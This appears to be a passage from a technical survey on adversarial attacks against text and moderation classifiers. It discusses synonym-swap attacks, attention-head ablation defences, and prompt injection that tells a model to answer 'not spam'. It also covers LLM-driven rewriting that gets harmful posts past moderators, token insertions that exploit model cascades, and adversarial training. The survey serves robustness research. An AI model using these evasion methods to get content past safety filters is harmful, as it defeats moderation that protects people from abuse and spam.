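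### Coded speech without an attack

Classifiers also mislabel text whose writers weren't trying to fool them. Members of a forum may call someone "a real genius" as an insult, or use a nickname that only regular readers recognise. The classifier gets these wrong because its training data didn't cover such language. These errors don't count as evasion attacks under the formal definition, because the writer didn't edit an original text x that the classifier had labelled correctly.

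Deliberate evasion isn't always malicious, and some people use methods like a spammer's to avoid censorship. *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022) cites research on political activists in China who replaced censored words with others that sound the same, to get past keyword filters on the social network Weibo. Once enough people use such a substitute, it can become an ordinary word, and later writers may use it without thinking of the filter.

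The text alone is often not enough to tell why a word is misspelled. "Stuipd" could be a typing error, a joke or an attempt to get past a moderator. The writer's earlier attempts are better evidence. Someone who posts an insult, has it blocked and then resubmits it with a dot in the middle is probably evading the filter. An invisible character inside "funding" is also unlikely to be meant for the reader, who can't see it, especially when it appears in a million emails on the same day.

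## Why does a small edit change the answer?

Researchers have offered three main explanations for why swapping "superb" for "sumptuous" can turn a classifier's answer from positive to negative. One is that classifiers rely on a few cue words that went with a label in the training data, so changing one of them removes much of the evidence. Another is that attacks bring in words that were rare in training, about which the classifier learned little. The last is that an attacker tries many edits and keeps the worst, while an accuracy figure describes typical text. More than one of these can be true, but they make different predictions:

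| Test | Cue words | Rare words | Worst-case search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace random words with random synonyms | Little harm | Much harm | Little harm |
| Allow only substitutes as common as the originals | Attack still works | Attack fails | Attack works if enough candidates remain |
| Make further random changes to an attacked text | Wrong label stays | Wrong label stays | Correct label usually returns |

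### Cue words

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) studied a task in which a model reads a claim and a reason, then picks which of two assumptions connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best run got 77% of the questions right, three points below the average for untrained people.

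In 64% of the questions, only one of the two assumptions contained "not", and that assumption was correct 61% of the time. Niven and Kao then hid the claim and the reason, so the task could not be solved by reasoning, but BERT's best run still got 71%. They also added a copy of each test question with the claim negated and the correct answer switched, so that no word in the assumptions favoured either answer. BERT's best run fell to 53%, and its average was 50%.

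"Not" can't be the only cue. It applied to 77% of the test questions and gave the right answer in 52% of those, so a model that followed it there and guessed on the rest would score about 0.77 × 0.52 + 0.23 × 0.50 = 52%. BERT probably combined many weaker cues. The dataset had only 1,210 training questions, so accidental patterns were more likely than in a large collection of reviews.

Jin and colleagues cite this work to explain why TextFooler ranks words before changing them. Their attack on randomly chosen words had weak results, which fits the idea.

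Cue words help explain which words to change, but they don't fully explain why swapping in a synonym changes the answer. "Superb" is good evidence that a review is positive, but so is "magnificent". A classifier that had learned both words well would give the same answer after the swap.

### Rare words

Many synonyms are rare in the classifier's training data. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes et al., 2020) gives the example of "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy", which RoBERTa labelled positive with 99.9% confidence. The PWWS attack replaced "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous", which changed the label to negative. In the IMDB training reviews, the words that PWWS replaced typically occurred about 1,000 times, and their substitutes about 80 times.

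*LongTail-Swap* (2025), a benchmark of sentence pairs, found that recent language models also perform much worse on rare words than on frequent ones.

But rarity alone does limited damage. Mozes and colleagues also replaced random words in IMDB reviews with random synonyms, and then repeated this with the synonym that most reduced the classifier's confidence. In both cases they changed at most 20% of the words. These are the resulting accuracies:

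| Edit | RoBERTa | Convolutional network | LSTM network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 86.0% | 83.1% |
| Random words, random synonyms | 87.3% | 73.0% | 64.7% |
| Random words, most damaging synonyms | 41.5% | 14.0% | 3.2% |
| PWWS | 41.0% | 10.2% | 1.6% |

In the attacks on RoBERTa, the typical random synonym occurred about 30 times in training and the typical damaging one about 37 times. Although the two sets of words were almost equally rare, the random synonyms lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by six points and the damaging ones by 52. Random synonyms lowered the accuracy of the two older networks more than RoBERTa's, so rarity may matter more for them.

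PWWS's substitutes were more common than the random synonyms. The drop in frequency may therefore come mainly from using a thesaurus, because most words in a thesaurus are rarer than those people normally write.

When Mozes and colleagues allowed only substitutes as common as the original words, the attacks became much weaker. They point out that this also left fewer substitutes to search through, so the attacks may have weakened either for that reason or because the substitutes were no longer rarer than the original words.

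People can fool a classifier with common words. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, analysed the edits of the 43 online workers who had attacked a sentiment classifier by hand. The words the workers replaced were typically 1.8 times as common as their substitutes, compared with 12 times for TextFooler. The drop in frequency was about the same in successful and failed attempts.

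The workers succeeded more often when the words they replaced had a large influence on the classifier's score, though the correlation was modest (0.26). Whether those words expressed sentiment made no significant difference. These results support the cue-word explanation and suggest that the cues aren't simply the words a reader would pick.

Retraining provides the best evidence that unfamiliar text matters. Hauser and colleagues trained BERT on its original training texts plus copies in which they had replaced important words with random near-synonyms. TextFooler's success rate fell from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp and from 85.0% to 52.4% on AG News. The type of edit may matter as well as the particular words. *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations* (2021) found that how well a model learns to identify a type of edit predicts how robust it is to that edit.

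### Worst-case search

Suppose a classifier gives the wrong label for 1% of the acceptable edits of a text. Someone who makes one such edit by chance will rarely see an error. An attacker who tries n independent edits finds at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

which is 63% for 100 edits and over 99% for 500. Attacks guided by scores need fewer tries. However, if a particular text has no errors among its acceptable edits, no amount of searching will help.

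Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) made a similar argument about images in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, presenting evidence that adversarial examples and ordinary errors on randomly corrupted images have the same underlying cause. If text works the same way, classifiers that make more mistakes on random synonyms should also be easier to attack. The three models in the table fit this pattern, but three is a small sample, and RoBERTa may be better at everything.

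A more direct test checks whether attacked texts are isolated errors. Hauser and colleagues made eight versions of each text, each time replacing a random 40% of the words other than stop words, and added up the classifier's scores for them. With an ordinarily trained BERT, this cut TextFooler's success rate on Yelp from 90.5% to 6.1%, while accuracy on unedited reviews fell from 97.3% to 94.5%. The extra changes usually restored the correct label, even though they introduced more unfamiliar words. This result fits the explanation that attacks succeed through worst-case search, but explanations based on cue words or rare words don't predict it.

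The explanations work best together. The attacker can focus on the words that most affect the classifier's answer and try unfamiliar synonyms, which the classifier may be more likely to get wrong. But most of these synonyms don't change the answer, so the attacker still has to search for ones that do.

### Switching off one attention head

In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) looked for the parts inside toxicity classifiers through which an attack works. The results here come from the paper's later revision. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on Jigsaw, a dataset of comments written by people, and ToxiGen, a dataset of statements that the language model GPT-3 wrote about 13 minority groups. They also tested Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter language model that labels text as safe or unsafe.

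All these models contain attention heads, small units that combine information from different tokens. BERT and RoBERTa have 144 each, and Llama Guard 2 has 1,024. For BERT and RoBERTa, the researchers proceeded as follows:

1. Switch off one head at a time by replacing its output with zeros, and measure how much the loss rises on ordinary texts.
2. Attack 7,400 texts with a white-box method that moves the embeddings in a direction that raises the loss, then picks the nearest real tokens.
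3. Switch off each head again, this time on the successfully attacked texts. If the loss falls, the attack works partly through that head.
4. Switch off the heads with the largest effect and measure accuracy on both ordinary and attacked texts.

An attack doesn't have to remove the most obvious cue to change the label. In one example, the attack changed "observations" to "terms" in a sentence that called someone's observations typical of "most imbeciles". The insult was still there, but the classifier labeled the edited sentence non-toxic.

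The table shows the effect of switching off the most important head. The last column is the points regained times the attack's success rate, an estimate of the gain across all texts, including those on which the attack failed.

| Model and dataset | Attack succeeded on | Head switched off | Points regained on those texts | Points regained on all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 67.9% | Layer 9, head 5 | 50.5 | 34 |
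| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 32.6% | Layer 6, head 1 | 70.4 | 23 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 69.1% | Layer 9, head 5 | 23.6 | 16 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 60.8% | Layer 6, head 1 | 23.5 | 14 |
| Llama Guard 2, ToxiGen | 80.5% | Layer 1, head 29 | 37.3 | 30 |

For BERT and RoBERTa, the same head ranked first on both datasets. When the researchers chose the heads using half of the attacked texts, the gains on the other half were within about a point of those in the table, so the gains did not depend on testing the heads on the same texts used to choose them.

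On ToxiGen, the heads that mattered for attacked texts were mostly different from those that mattered for ordinary texts. On Jigsaw, the same head mattered most for both the attack and ordinary texts. Furniturewala and Zubiaga suggest that Jigsaw's labels are easier to predict from individual words, so the models rely more on one head. Their paper's conclusion still describes the two sets of heads as disjoint, which the Jigsaw result contradicts.

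### Near-zero accuracy on which texts?

Furniturewala and Zubiaga report that the attack reduced BERT's and RoBERTa's accuracy to between 0.06% and 0.21%. These figures appear to cover only the texts on which the attack succeeded, where accuracy is close to zero by definition. On Jigsaw, the attack failed on 67.4% of the texts tried against RoBERTa, so RoBERTa's accuracy over all 7,400 texts after the attack was probably between 61% and 67%, depending on how the researchers counted texts RoBERTa had already misclassified.

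The success rate for Llama Guard 2 has a similar problem. The attack reportedly succeeded on 80.5% of ToxiGen texts, but the model classified only about 69% correctly before any attack, so some of the successes were probably texts it had already misclassified.

The mix of labels matters even more. Only 583 of the 7,400 Jigsaw texts were toxic, so at least three-quarters of the successful attacks on RoBERTa made a harmless comment look toxic. Someone trying to get an insult past a filter wants to make a toxic comment look harmless.

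Furniturewala and Zubiaga also varied the share of toxic comments. With two heads switched off, RoBERTa regained 87.1 points when 10% of the attacked comments were toxic, but only 9.9 points when 90% were. If t is the toxic share, then

points regained = t × (gain on toxic comments) + (1 − t) × (gain on harmless comments)

Solving this for the two mixtures gives a gain of about 97 points on harmless comments and almost zero on toxic ones. For BERT, the gains are about 74 and zero. On Jigsaw, switching off these heads therefore corrects the answer for harmless comments that the attack had made look toxic, but for practically none of the toxic comments it had made look harmless. The method looks better on ToxiGen, where the same calculation gives gains of about 13 points for BERT and 40 for RoBERTa on toxic texts.

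The main Jigsaw head likely detects signs of toxicity, so the model labels fewer comments as toxic without it. This also means the method can reduce accuracy more than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports a loss of at most 0.6 points on ordinary text, but for Jigsaw, that was measured on a test set in which 7.9% of comments are toxic. On a balanced set, switching off one head lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 11.6 points.

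### Differences between groups

Furniturewala and Zubiaga also measured recovery by the group each comment was about. With two heads switched off, BERT regained 100 points on attacked Jigsaw comments about people with intellectual or learning disabilities, 90.0 on those about Hindus and 81.8 on those about Buddhists. It regained only 49.7 on comments about Black people and 50.0 on those about bisexual people. On ToxiGen, recovery was highest for statements about Native Americans, at 40.6 points for BERT and 43.2 for RoBERTa.

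The researchers interpret this as unequal vulnerability, but the figures measure how well the repair works, not how often the attack succeeds against each group. Some groups may also be very small, since the ToxiGen results for BERT come from 717 attacked texts divided among 13 groups, an average of about 55 per group.

The share of toxic comments could also explain part of the gap on Jigsaw. Since the repair helps almost only harmless comments there, a group will show less recovery if more of the attacked comments about it are toxic. Measuring recovery separately for toxic and harmless comments within each group would test this.

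### Could the attacker try again?

An attacker who knew that a head had been switched off could run the same attack on the modified model. Furniturewala and Zubiaga don't test this. They measure the recovery on texts edited to fool the original model, so the 70.4 points show that many old adversarial examples stop working but don't show whether new ones are harder to find.

In their own tests, ToxiGen texts edited to fool BERT fooled Llama Guard 2 only 14.6% of the time, and those edited to fool RoBERTa only 8.3%, but attacking Llama Guard 2 directly had a reported success rate of 80.5%. A model with one head switched off is much closer to the original than Llama Guard 2 is to BERT, so texts edited to fool the original should transfer better, but a new search could still find other errors. To measure how much switching off the head protects the model, researchers would need to rerun the attack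 with it off and report the success rate separately for toxic and harmless texts.

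## Are large language models harder to fool?

Typing errors and synonyms chosen without feedback from the model rarely fool a model such as GPT-4o. Attacks that adapt to the model's answers still succeed, even against models from 2026. Test results therefore depend heavily on whether the researchers searched for edits by querying the model itself or reused edits made for another one.

### Two ways to build the classifier

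A language model normally outputs a score for every token that could come next in a text. Developers can turn it into a classifier in two ways.

One way to turn a large language model into a classifier is to fine-tune it. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) replaced the layer that scores next tokens with one that outputs a score for each label, then trained each model on 20,000 labelled examples. The resulting models work like BERT classifiers, so the usual attacks apply without changes.

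The other way is to write an instruction, such as "Label this review as positive or negative", and put the review after it. The model answers in words, and a program converts the answer into a label. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled training examples.

When a large language model classifies text by following an instruction, the service may return only the answer, which limits the attacker to a label-only attack. But if the model also explains its answer, the explanation can reveal which phrase caused the text to be flagged, and this is more useful to the attacker than a score.

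A query to a model with 14 billion parameters also takes roughly 100 times as much computation as a query to BERT, and TextFooler made over 1,100 queries for an average IMDB review. The added expense matters less to someone posting on a forum than to a researcher who pays for each query, because the forum's operator pays for the computation.

The wording of the instruction can also affect the label. PromptRobust, a 2023 test, made small changes to the instructions rather than to the texts being classified, and *JevAdvBench* (2026) notes that even a formatting change that keeps the meaning can shift a model's accuracy. Spammers can't normally edit a filter's instruction, so these tests measure how dependable the classifier is, not how easily someone can evade it. But they do suggest that a text that evades a classifier under one instruction may fail on a service that uses another.

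An attacker can also add an instruction to the text, such as a sentence telling the model to answer "not spam", though a human reader would easily notice it. Sultana and colleagues tried this "prompt injection" on five datasets. It fooled Llama-3-70B on 38% to 100% of the texts, but GPT-4o on at most 5.8%. They attribute the difference to OpenAI training GPT-4o to prioritize the developer's instructions over the user's.

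### Old examples and small models

The 2021 benchmark AdvGLUE is a fixed collection of adversarial examples that its creators made by attacking BERT-type models and checked with human annotators. Researchers later used the same collection to test much larger models. A good score means the new model doesn't share the old models' mistakes, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes an attacker would find by attacking the new model directly.

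Other studies use the term "large language model" for models that are now very small. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) compared BERT (110 million parameters), RoBERTa (125 million) and Flan-T5 (250 million). TextFooler succeeded against BERT on 45 of 48 texts, while RoBERTa and Flan-T5 had reported attack success rates of 0%.

The zero success rates for attacks on RoBERTa and BERT are weak evidence that these models are hard to fool. RoBERTa's rate comes from seven attacked texts, and an attack that succeeds on a third of texts would have about a 6% chance of failing on all seven. The researchers also tested RoBERTa on question answering instead of sentiment, and its accuracy before the attack is 35% in one table and 20% in another. BERT's accuracy on film reviews was 48%, about what guessing would give, so the model probably wasn't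 working properly as a sentiment classifier. In Wang and Lin's larger test, TextFooler cut RoBERTa's accuracy to below 9%.

Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, attacked five BERT-type models that label Arabic tweets as positive or negative. Adding diacritics, the optional marks that show vowels, cut AraBERT's accuracy from 94% to 2%, but MARBERT's only from 99% to 94%. Replacing letters with similar-looking ones cut AraBERT's accuracy to 0% and MARBERT's to 86%.

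AraBERT was trained mainly on formal Arabic, while MARBERT's training data included tweets in many dialects, some mixing Arabic with other scripts. Alajmi and colleagues suggest that training on this messier text made MARBERT more robust. If so, large language models may benefit too, since they learn from far more, and more varied, text. However, some of the edits may have changed the meaning, because different diacritics can turn an Arabic word into another word.

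Paraphrases cut MARBERT's accuracy to 14%, so it did no better than the other models. All five models received the same paraphrases, which were not chosen to exploit the weaknesses of any one model. The average fall of 76 points is suspiciously large for an attack without such a search. Many of the paraphrases may have lost the original sentiment, since their average USE similarity to the originals was only 0.61.

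### Does robustness grow with size?

Howe and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models of many sizes, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters in the Pythia family and from 0.5 to 14 billion in the Qwen2.5 family. Their main attack, GCG, adds ten tokens to the end of a text and uses gradients to improve them one at a time, much as HotFlip does. It searches separately for each text and each model. The researchers checked a sample by hand to confirm that the added tokens didn't change the correct label.

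On IMDB reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When the models had to judge which of two words is longer, size made no clear difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on IMDB but not on spam.

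Each attack on a larger model takes more computation. Larger Pythia models also needed more rounds of search to fool, though Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed about the same number. At every size, the success rate rose steadily as attackers used more computation. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the attacker stopped early.

These classifiers were not specially trained to resist attacks, and a string of ten optimised tokens is a different kind of edit from a synonym swap. Evidence on edits in ordinary language is also mixed. *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* is a 2026 study of models that sort requests by type.

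In that study, GPT-4o rewrote maths problems to look like programming tasks, at three levels of disguise. GPT-5 recognised 98%, 98% and 64% of them as maths, compared with 93%, 64% and 34% for the smaller GPT-5-Nano. Lighter classifiers scored close to zero on the hardest level. GPT-4o wasn't searching for either model's mistakes, so these figures don't show how well GPT-5 would perform against a direct attack.

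*ZeroGAR* (2026) found that stronger models were easier to fool in systems that label items in a network partly from their text. Systems built on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B lost more than 22% of their accuracy when the text was edited, compared with 16% for the older and weaker Vicuna-7B. This may be because the stronger models rely more on the text.

Word-swap attacks have had equally uneven results. PivotAttack fooled a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 less often than BERT, but it fooled Gemma 3 more often than BERT. Belde and colleagues' attack fooled a Llama 3 classifier almost every time. So newer and larger models aren't reliably safe from synonym attacks when the attacker can test possible swaps on them.

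### Small edits against moderation systems

In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) tried three older attacks on 13 systems that detect harmful text. Two misspell words, and the third is a version of TextFooler that uses look-alike characters. GPT-4o missed 8% to 10% of the edited texts, while ShieldGemma 2B, a small Google model built for moderation, missed about 62%.

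This looks like strong evidence that some models are much more robust than others, but the rates include texts that the systems missed before any editing. The paper also gives those earlier rates for ten of the systems, by category of harm:

| System | Missed before editing, by category | Missed after TextFooler edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% to 11% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0% to 8% | 7.6% |
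| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2% to 25% | 23.3% |
| Perspective | 6% to 38% | 32.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 25% to 55% | 38.2% |

For all ten systems, the rate after editing falls within the range seen before editing. The edits may have had very little effect, and the gaps between systems may mostly reflect how well each one detects ordinary harmful text. The three attacks also had almost identical results on most systems, which would be surprising if each attack had searched separately for every system's mistakes. The researchers may have reused one set of edited texts.

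Sultana and colleagues avoid the first problem by attacking only texts that the model had labelled correctly. They compared their feedback loop, in which language models revise a text after each failure, with PromptAttack, which asks a language model for typos, synonyms or paraphrases without analysing why the target model gave its label. PromptAttack succeeded against GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B on at most 1.15% of texts in any dataset. The feedback loop succeeded against GPT-4o on 47% of spam emails, 65% of false news claims, and most of the hateful posts and toxic comments. Some of those rewrites had lost the offence or the false claim, so the real success rates are lower, but this explains only part of the gap between the two methods.

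Their results also show that the choice of attacking model can distort a comparison of targets. When Llama-3-70B wrote and checked the rewrites, the attack on Llama-3-70B itself succeeded for 86% of toxic comments. When GPT-4o wrote and checked them, that rate fell to 53%. Llama's similarity checks were lenient, and in a simpler version of the attack they passed rewrites that kept only fragments of the original. When GPT-4o attacked both models, Llama-3-70B was no easier to fool overall than GPT-4o, although Llama looks weaker in the main results.

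### Rewrites against models from 2026

The most current evidence comes from Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHarmBench*, who tested seven leading models as moderators of Chinese posts. They started with 5,002 real posts that had slipped past a platform's moderation and that users had then reported. The posts included abuse, pornography, gambling and spam. The attack works on groups of up to 25 similar posts:

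1. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, rewrites the posts using a shared strategy, such as words that sound alike, split characters or coded expressions.
2. The target model decides whether to block each post and gives a reason.
3. DeepSeek judges whether a reader would still recognise the harmful intent.
4. DeepSeek uses the results to revise the strategy, and keeps the new version only if it scores better.

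After 12 rounds, the average share of posts that got through with their harmful intent intact had risen from 38.4% to 80.3%. For three of the models, the researchers also tested rewrites made against one of the other two:

| Target model | Original posts missed | Missed when rewritten for another model | Missed when rewritten for this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 49% to 53% | 73.1% |
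| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 50% to 53% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 53% to 55% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | not tested | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | not tested | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | not tested | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | not tested | 88.8% |

Rewrites made for another model caused only about 40% to 50% as many extra misses as a direct attack. Testing with those rewrites alone would have made these models look much more robust than they are.

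The 80.3% includes posts that the models missed from the start, so it isn't an attack success rate in the usual sense. If it includes all of those posts, the attack succeeded on about 68% of the posts that the models had originally caught. The starting posts were also unusually hard to catch, since they had already evaded one moderation system. The instructions favoured letting posts through, since the one for posts that advertise contact details has the model allow a post when the evidence is insufficient.

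Human reviewers agreed that the harmful intent remained in 84% of a sample of successful rewrites. They also found harmful intent in 77% of the rewrites that got through but that DeepSeek had judged too obscure, so Jian and colleagues call their 80.3% success rate a conservative lower bound. However, correcting for both kinds of error gives a range of about 67% to 82%, so the true rate could be somewhat lower than they reported.

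The attack also depends on a capable rewriting model that complies with the request. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, replacing DeepSeek with Qwen3-32B reduced the final rate from 73.0% to 39.9%, barely more than the 37.1% of original posts that Gemini missed. With GPT-5.5 as the rewriter, the rate was 12.3%, mainly because GPT-5.5 refused, added warnings or wrote harmless versions.

These rewrites change far more than a few words, so the study doesn't measure resistance to small edits. *JevAdvBench* reports that distracting sentences, synonyms and search-based edits barely affect Jev, a model for making calibrated decisions, but Jev is only one specialised model. There seems to be no published attack on sentiment labelling by a general language model released in 2026, so the older results don't establish how current models behave on that task.

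### When a cheap model answers first

Running a large model on every text is expensive, so some developers build a cascade. A small model first labels each text. A second small model, the decision module, then reads the text and label, and either accepts the label or passes the text to a large model. FrugalGPT, an influential cascade, reported cost savings of up to 98%.

Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, attacked the hand-over between the models. If the decision module accepts a wrong label, the large model never sees the text. For a cascade with two models,

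extra errors = P(stop early) × (small model's error rate − large model's error rate)

where "extra" means compared with using the large model alone, and both error rates cover only the texts on which the cascade stops early. An attacker can raise the extra errors by making the small model wrong more often, by making the cascade stop early more often, or both.

The attack adds eight tokens to the end of the text. The first two make the small model more likely to choose a wrong label. The next two target the decision module. If the small model is now wrong, they push the module to accept its label, and if it is still right, they push the module to pass the text on. The attack repeats these two steps for the last four tokens. Tokens aimed at the decision module could correct the small model's mistake, so the search gives priority to those that leave its label unchanged.

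Sun and colleagues ran the full attack on a cascade of GPT-2 and Phi-3-medium, then added the tokens it had found to texts for other cascades without a new search. These are the accuracies before and after:

| Cascade | Whole cascade | Small model alone | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, then Phi-3-medium (direct attack) | 78.0% → 21.0% | 48.0% → 16.0% | 76.0% → 63.0% |
| Grok 3 mini, then Claude Opus 4.5 (carried over) | 94.0% → 74.5% | 81.5% → 71.0% | 94.0% → 88.0% |
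| Claude 3 Haiku, then Gemini 3.1 Pro (carried over) | 91.0% → 75.5% | 80.0% → 72.0% | 92.0% → 89.0% |

The direct attack reduced the share of texts that the decision module handled correctly from 86.5% to 18%. Given the small model's accuracy, the cascade must have accepted a wrong label from GPT-2 on at least 66% of the texts, compared with at most 13.5% before the attack.

Sun and colleagues assume that a cascade's large model is at least as accurate as its small model on every group of texts, and argue that the cascade therefore makes more errors than the large model alone, even without an attack. Their first cascade doesn't fit that assumption. Before the attack, it was two points more accurate than Phi-3-medium alone, so GPT-2 must have been right on some texts that the larger model got wrong. Under attack, the cascade was 42 points less accurate than Phi-3-medium alone.

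An attacker can also push the decision module to pass every text on to the next model. On headlines about the price of gold, this raised the cascade's running cost by two-thirds and reduced its accuracy from 78% to 63%. The version of the attack that aims for wrong labels reduced accuracy to 23% and made the cascade cheaper to run, so an operator who watches only for rising costs would miss it.

The search picks tokens for their effect rather than their meaning, so a reader would probably notice them. The tokens tested on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also made for much older models, and a direct attack might do more damage. Even so, a developer who tested Claude Opus 4.5 alone would have measured a loss of six points, while the cascade built on it lost 19.5.

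## Do retraining and detection stop these attacks?

A developer can retrain a classifier on attacked texts, or leave it unchanged and check or clean each text before classifying it. Both defences usually work well on adversarial examples made against the undefended classifier. They work less well, and sometimes fail, when the attacker searches for new ones with the defence in place.

### Training against an attacker

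Adversarial training is a contest between two sides. The attacker looks for the edit that raises the classifier's loss the most, and the developer adjusts the model to lower the loss on that edit:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x is a training text with the correct label y, L is the loss, and S(x) is the set of edits of x that meet the constraints. S(x) is usually too large to search completely, so developers use an attack to approximate the inner maximum. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, minimise the average of

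L(θ, x, y) + α L(θ, A(θ, x, y), y)

where A(θ, x, y) is the text that the attack finds and α, which they set to 1, is the weight of the attacked text. In the invented TextFooler example, the original review has a loss of 0.04, while the edited version, "A quaint story with a sumptuous cast", has a loss of 0.87. Nearly all of the combined loss therefore comes from the attacked version.

With images, a gradient computation approximates the worst small change well, so developers can attack every batch of training images. With text, each example needs its own search, often with a second network to check similarity. Yoo and Qi found that TextFooler took 17,268 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews. At that rate, attacking their 20,000 training reviews once would take four days, and developers have to repeat the attack as the model changes.

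Yoo and Qi's own attack, A2T, took 5,988 seconds. It ranks words by their gradients instead of querying the model for every word, and it uses a smaller sentence encoder. They also attack only 20% of the training texts in each round, since attacking more didn't make the model more robust.

### Fixed examples, fresh examples and shifted embeddings

The simplest form of adversarial training attacks the finished classifier once, adds the successful examples to the training data with their correct labels, and trains again. But retraining changes the model, so the examples may not cover the new model's weaknesses. Yoo and Qi instead train for one round on ordinary texts and then for three more rounds, attacking the current model before each of those three.

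Training on shifted embeddings takes less computation than training on reworded texts because it needs no search over words. The developer uses the gradient to move a text's embeddings a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, then trains the model on the result. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, notes that this method works through the loss function and adds no new training texts. However, a real synonym may lie further from the original word than the shift reaches.

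These are the success rates of five attacks on BERT before and after training with A2T:

| Attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2T (used in training) | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% |
| Particle swarm | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% |

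The training helped most against the attack it used. It also helped against the other four on IMDB, but on MR it made almost no difference to three of them. Some of the benefit may come from more varied training data. When Yoo and Qi added reviews that they had translated into German and back, with no attack involved, A2T's success rate on IMDB fell from 42.9% to 33.1%. The retrained model was also slightly more accurate on unedited reviews in all three datasets.

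The retrained model looks much more robust when tested on old adversarial examples than when attacked again. It correctly classified 94% of the TextFooler-edited IMDB reviews that had fooled the original BERT, but a new TextFooler search still succeeded on 66% of reviews. On MR, it correctly classified 58% of the old examples, and the new search succeeded 91% of the time.

Retraining on edited text can do harm when the replacement words change the meaning. When Yoo and Qi trained on edits that took replacement words from a language model, which may suggest words with a different meaning, accuracy on unedited MR sentences fell from 85.4% to 83.8%. TextFooler's success rate on Yelp rose from 55.9% to 67.7%. One likely reason is that some edits changed the review's sentiment, so the model learned from wrong labels.

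### The disputed gain on film reviews

Jin and colleagues tested adversarial training on MR by adding TextFooler's successful examples to the training set and retraining BERT. They reported that accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7%, and that TextFooler had to change 21.0% of the words instead of 16.7%. Even if this gain is real, it is small. If the retrained model still classified 86.0% of unedited sentences correctly, the attack succeeded on 78% of those sentences, compared with 87% before retraining.

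Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that retraining did not make models significantly harder to fool on average. They attacked all 9,595 MR training sentences, which gave them 7,382 examples from TextFooler and 825 from their stricter version. They then trained five models on the original data, five with TextFooler's examples added and five with the stricter ones added, varying only the random starting point within each group. Alzantot and colleagues had also found no benefit from adversarial training with their genetic attack.

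Morris and colleagues suggest chance as the explanation. Robustness varied a lot between models with different starting points, and even between rounds of training for the same model. Jin and colleagues may have trained one model on each dataset and happened to get a more robust one the second time. Their paper doesn't mention repeated runs, so this is plausible but unconfirmed.

Yoo and Qi's results support Morris and colleagues' findings on MR. Yoo and Qi averaged three runs and generated fresh examples during training, yet TextFooler's success rate fell by only one point. The same method lowered the rate by 19 points on IMDB, so adversarial training can work. MR has fewer and much shorter training texts, so the attacked examples cover fewer words. The type of added text may matter too, since Hauser and colleagues made BERT much harder to fool on Yelp by training it on random near-synonyms.

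### Training against swaps and attacking by insertion

A model that resists word swaps may still be vulnerable to added text. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested this in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, using models that give a text a score instead of a label, such as those that rank passages for a search engine or rate a chatbot's answers. The table shows the results for rerankers, which reorder a search engine's initial results to improve the ranking. An insertion succeeds if adding an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage raises the passage's score. The edit counts are averages in which each failed attack counts as 512 edits.

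| Training | Token swaps: success rate | Token swaps: edits needed | Insertion: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.9% | 62 | 21.1% |
| With typing errors | 95.2% | 106 | 23.0% |
| With token swaps | 88.3% | 178 | 21.8% |
| With shifted embeddings | 97.6% | 76 | 20.1% |
| With inserted text | 100% | 52 | 0.2% |
| With all four | 94.5% | 151 | 0.3% |

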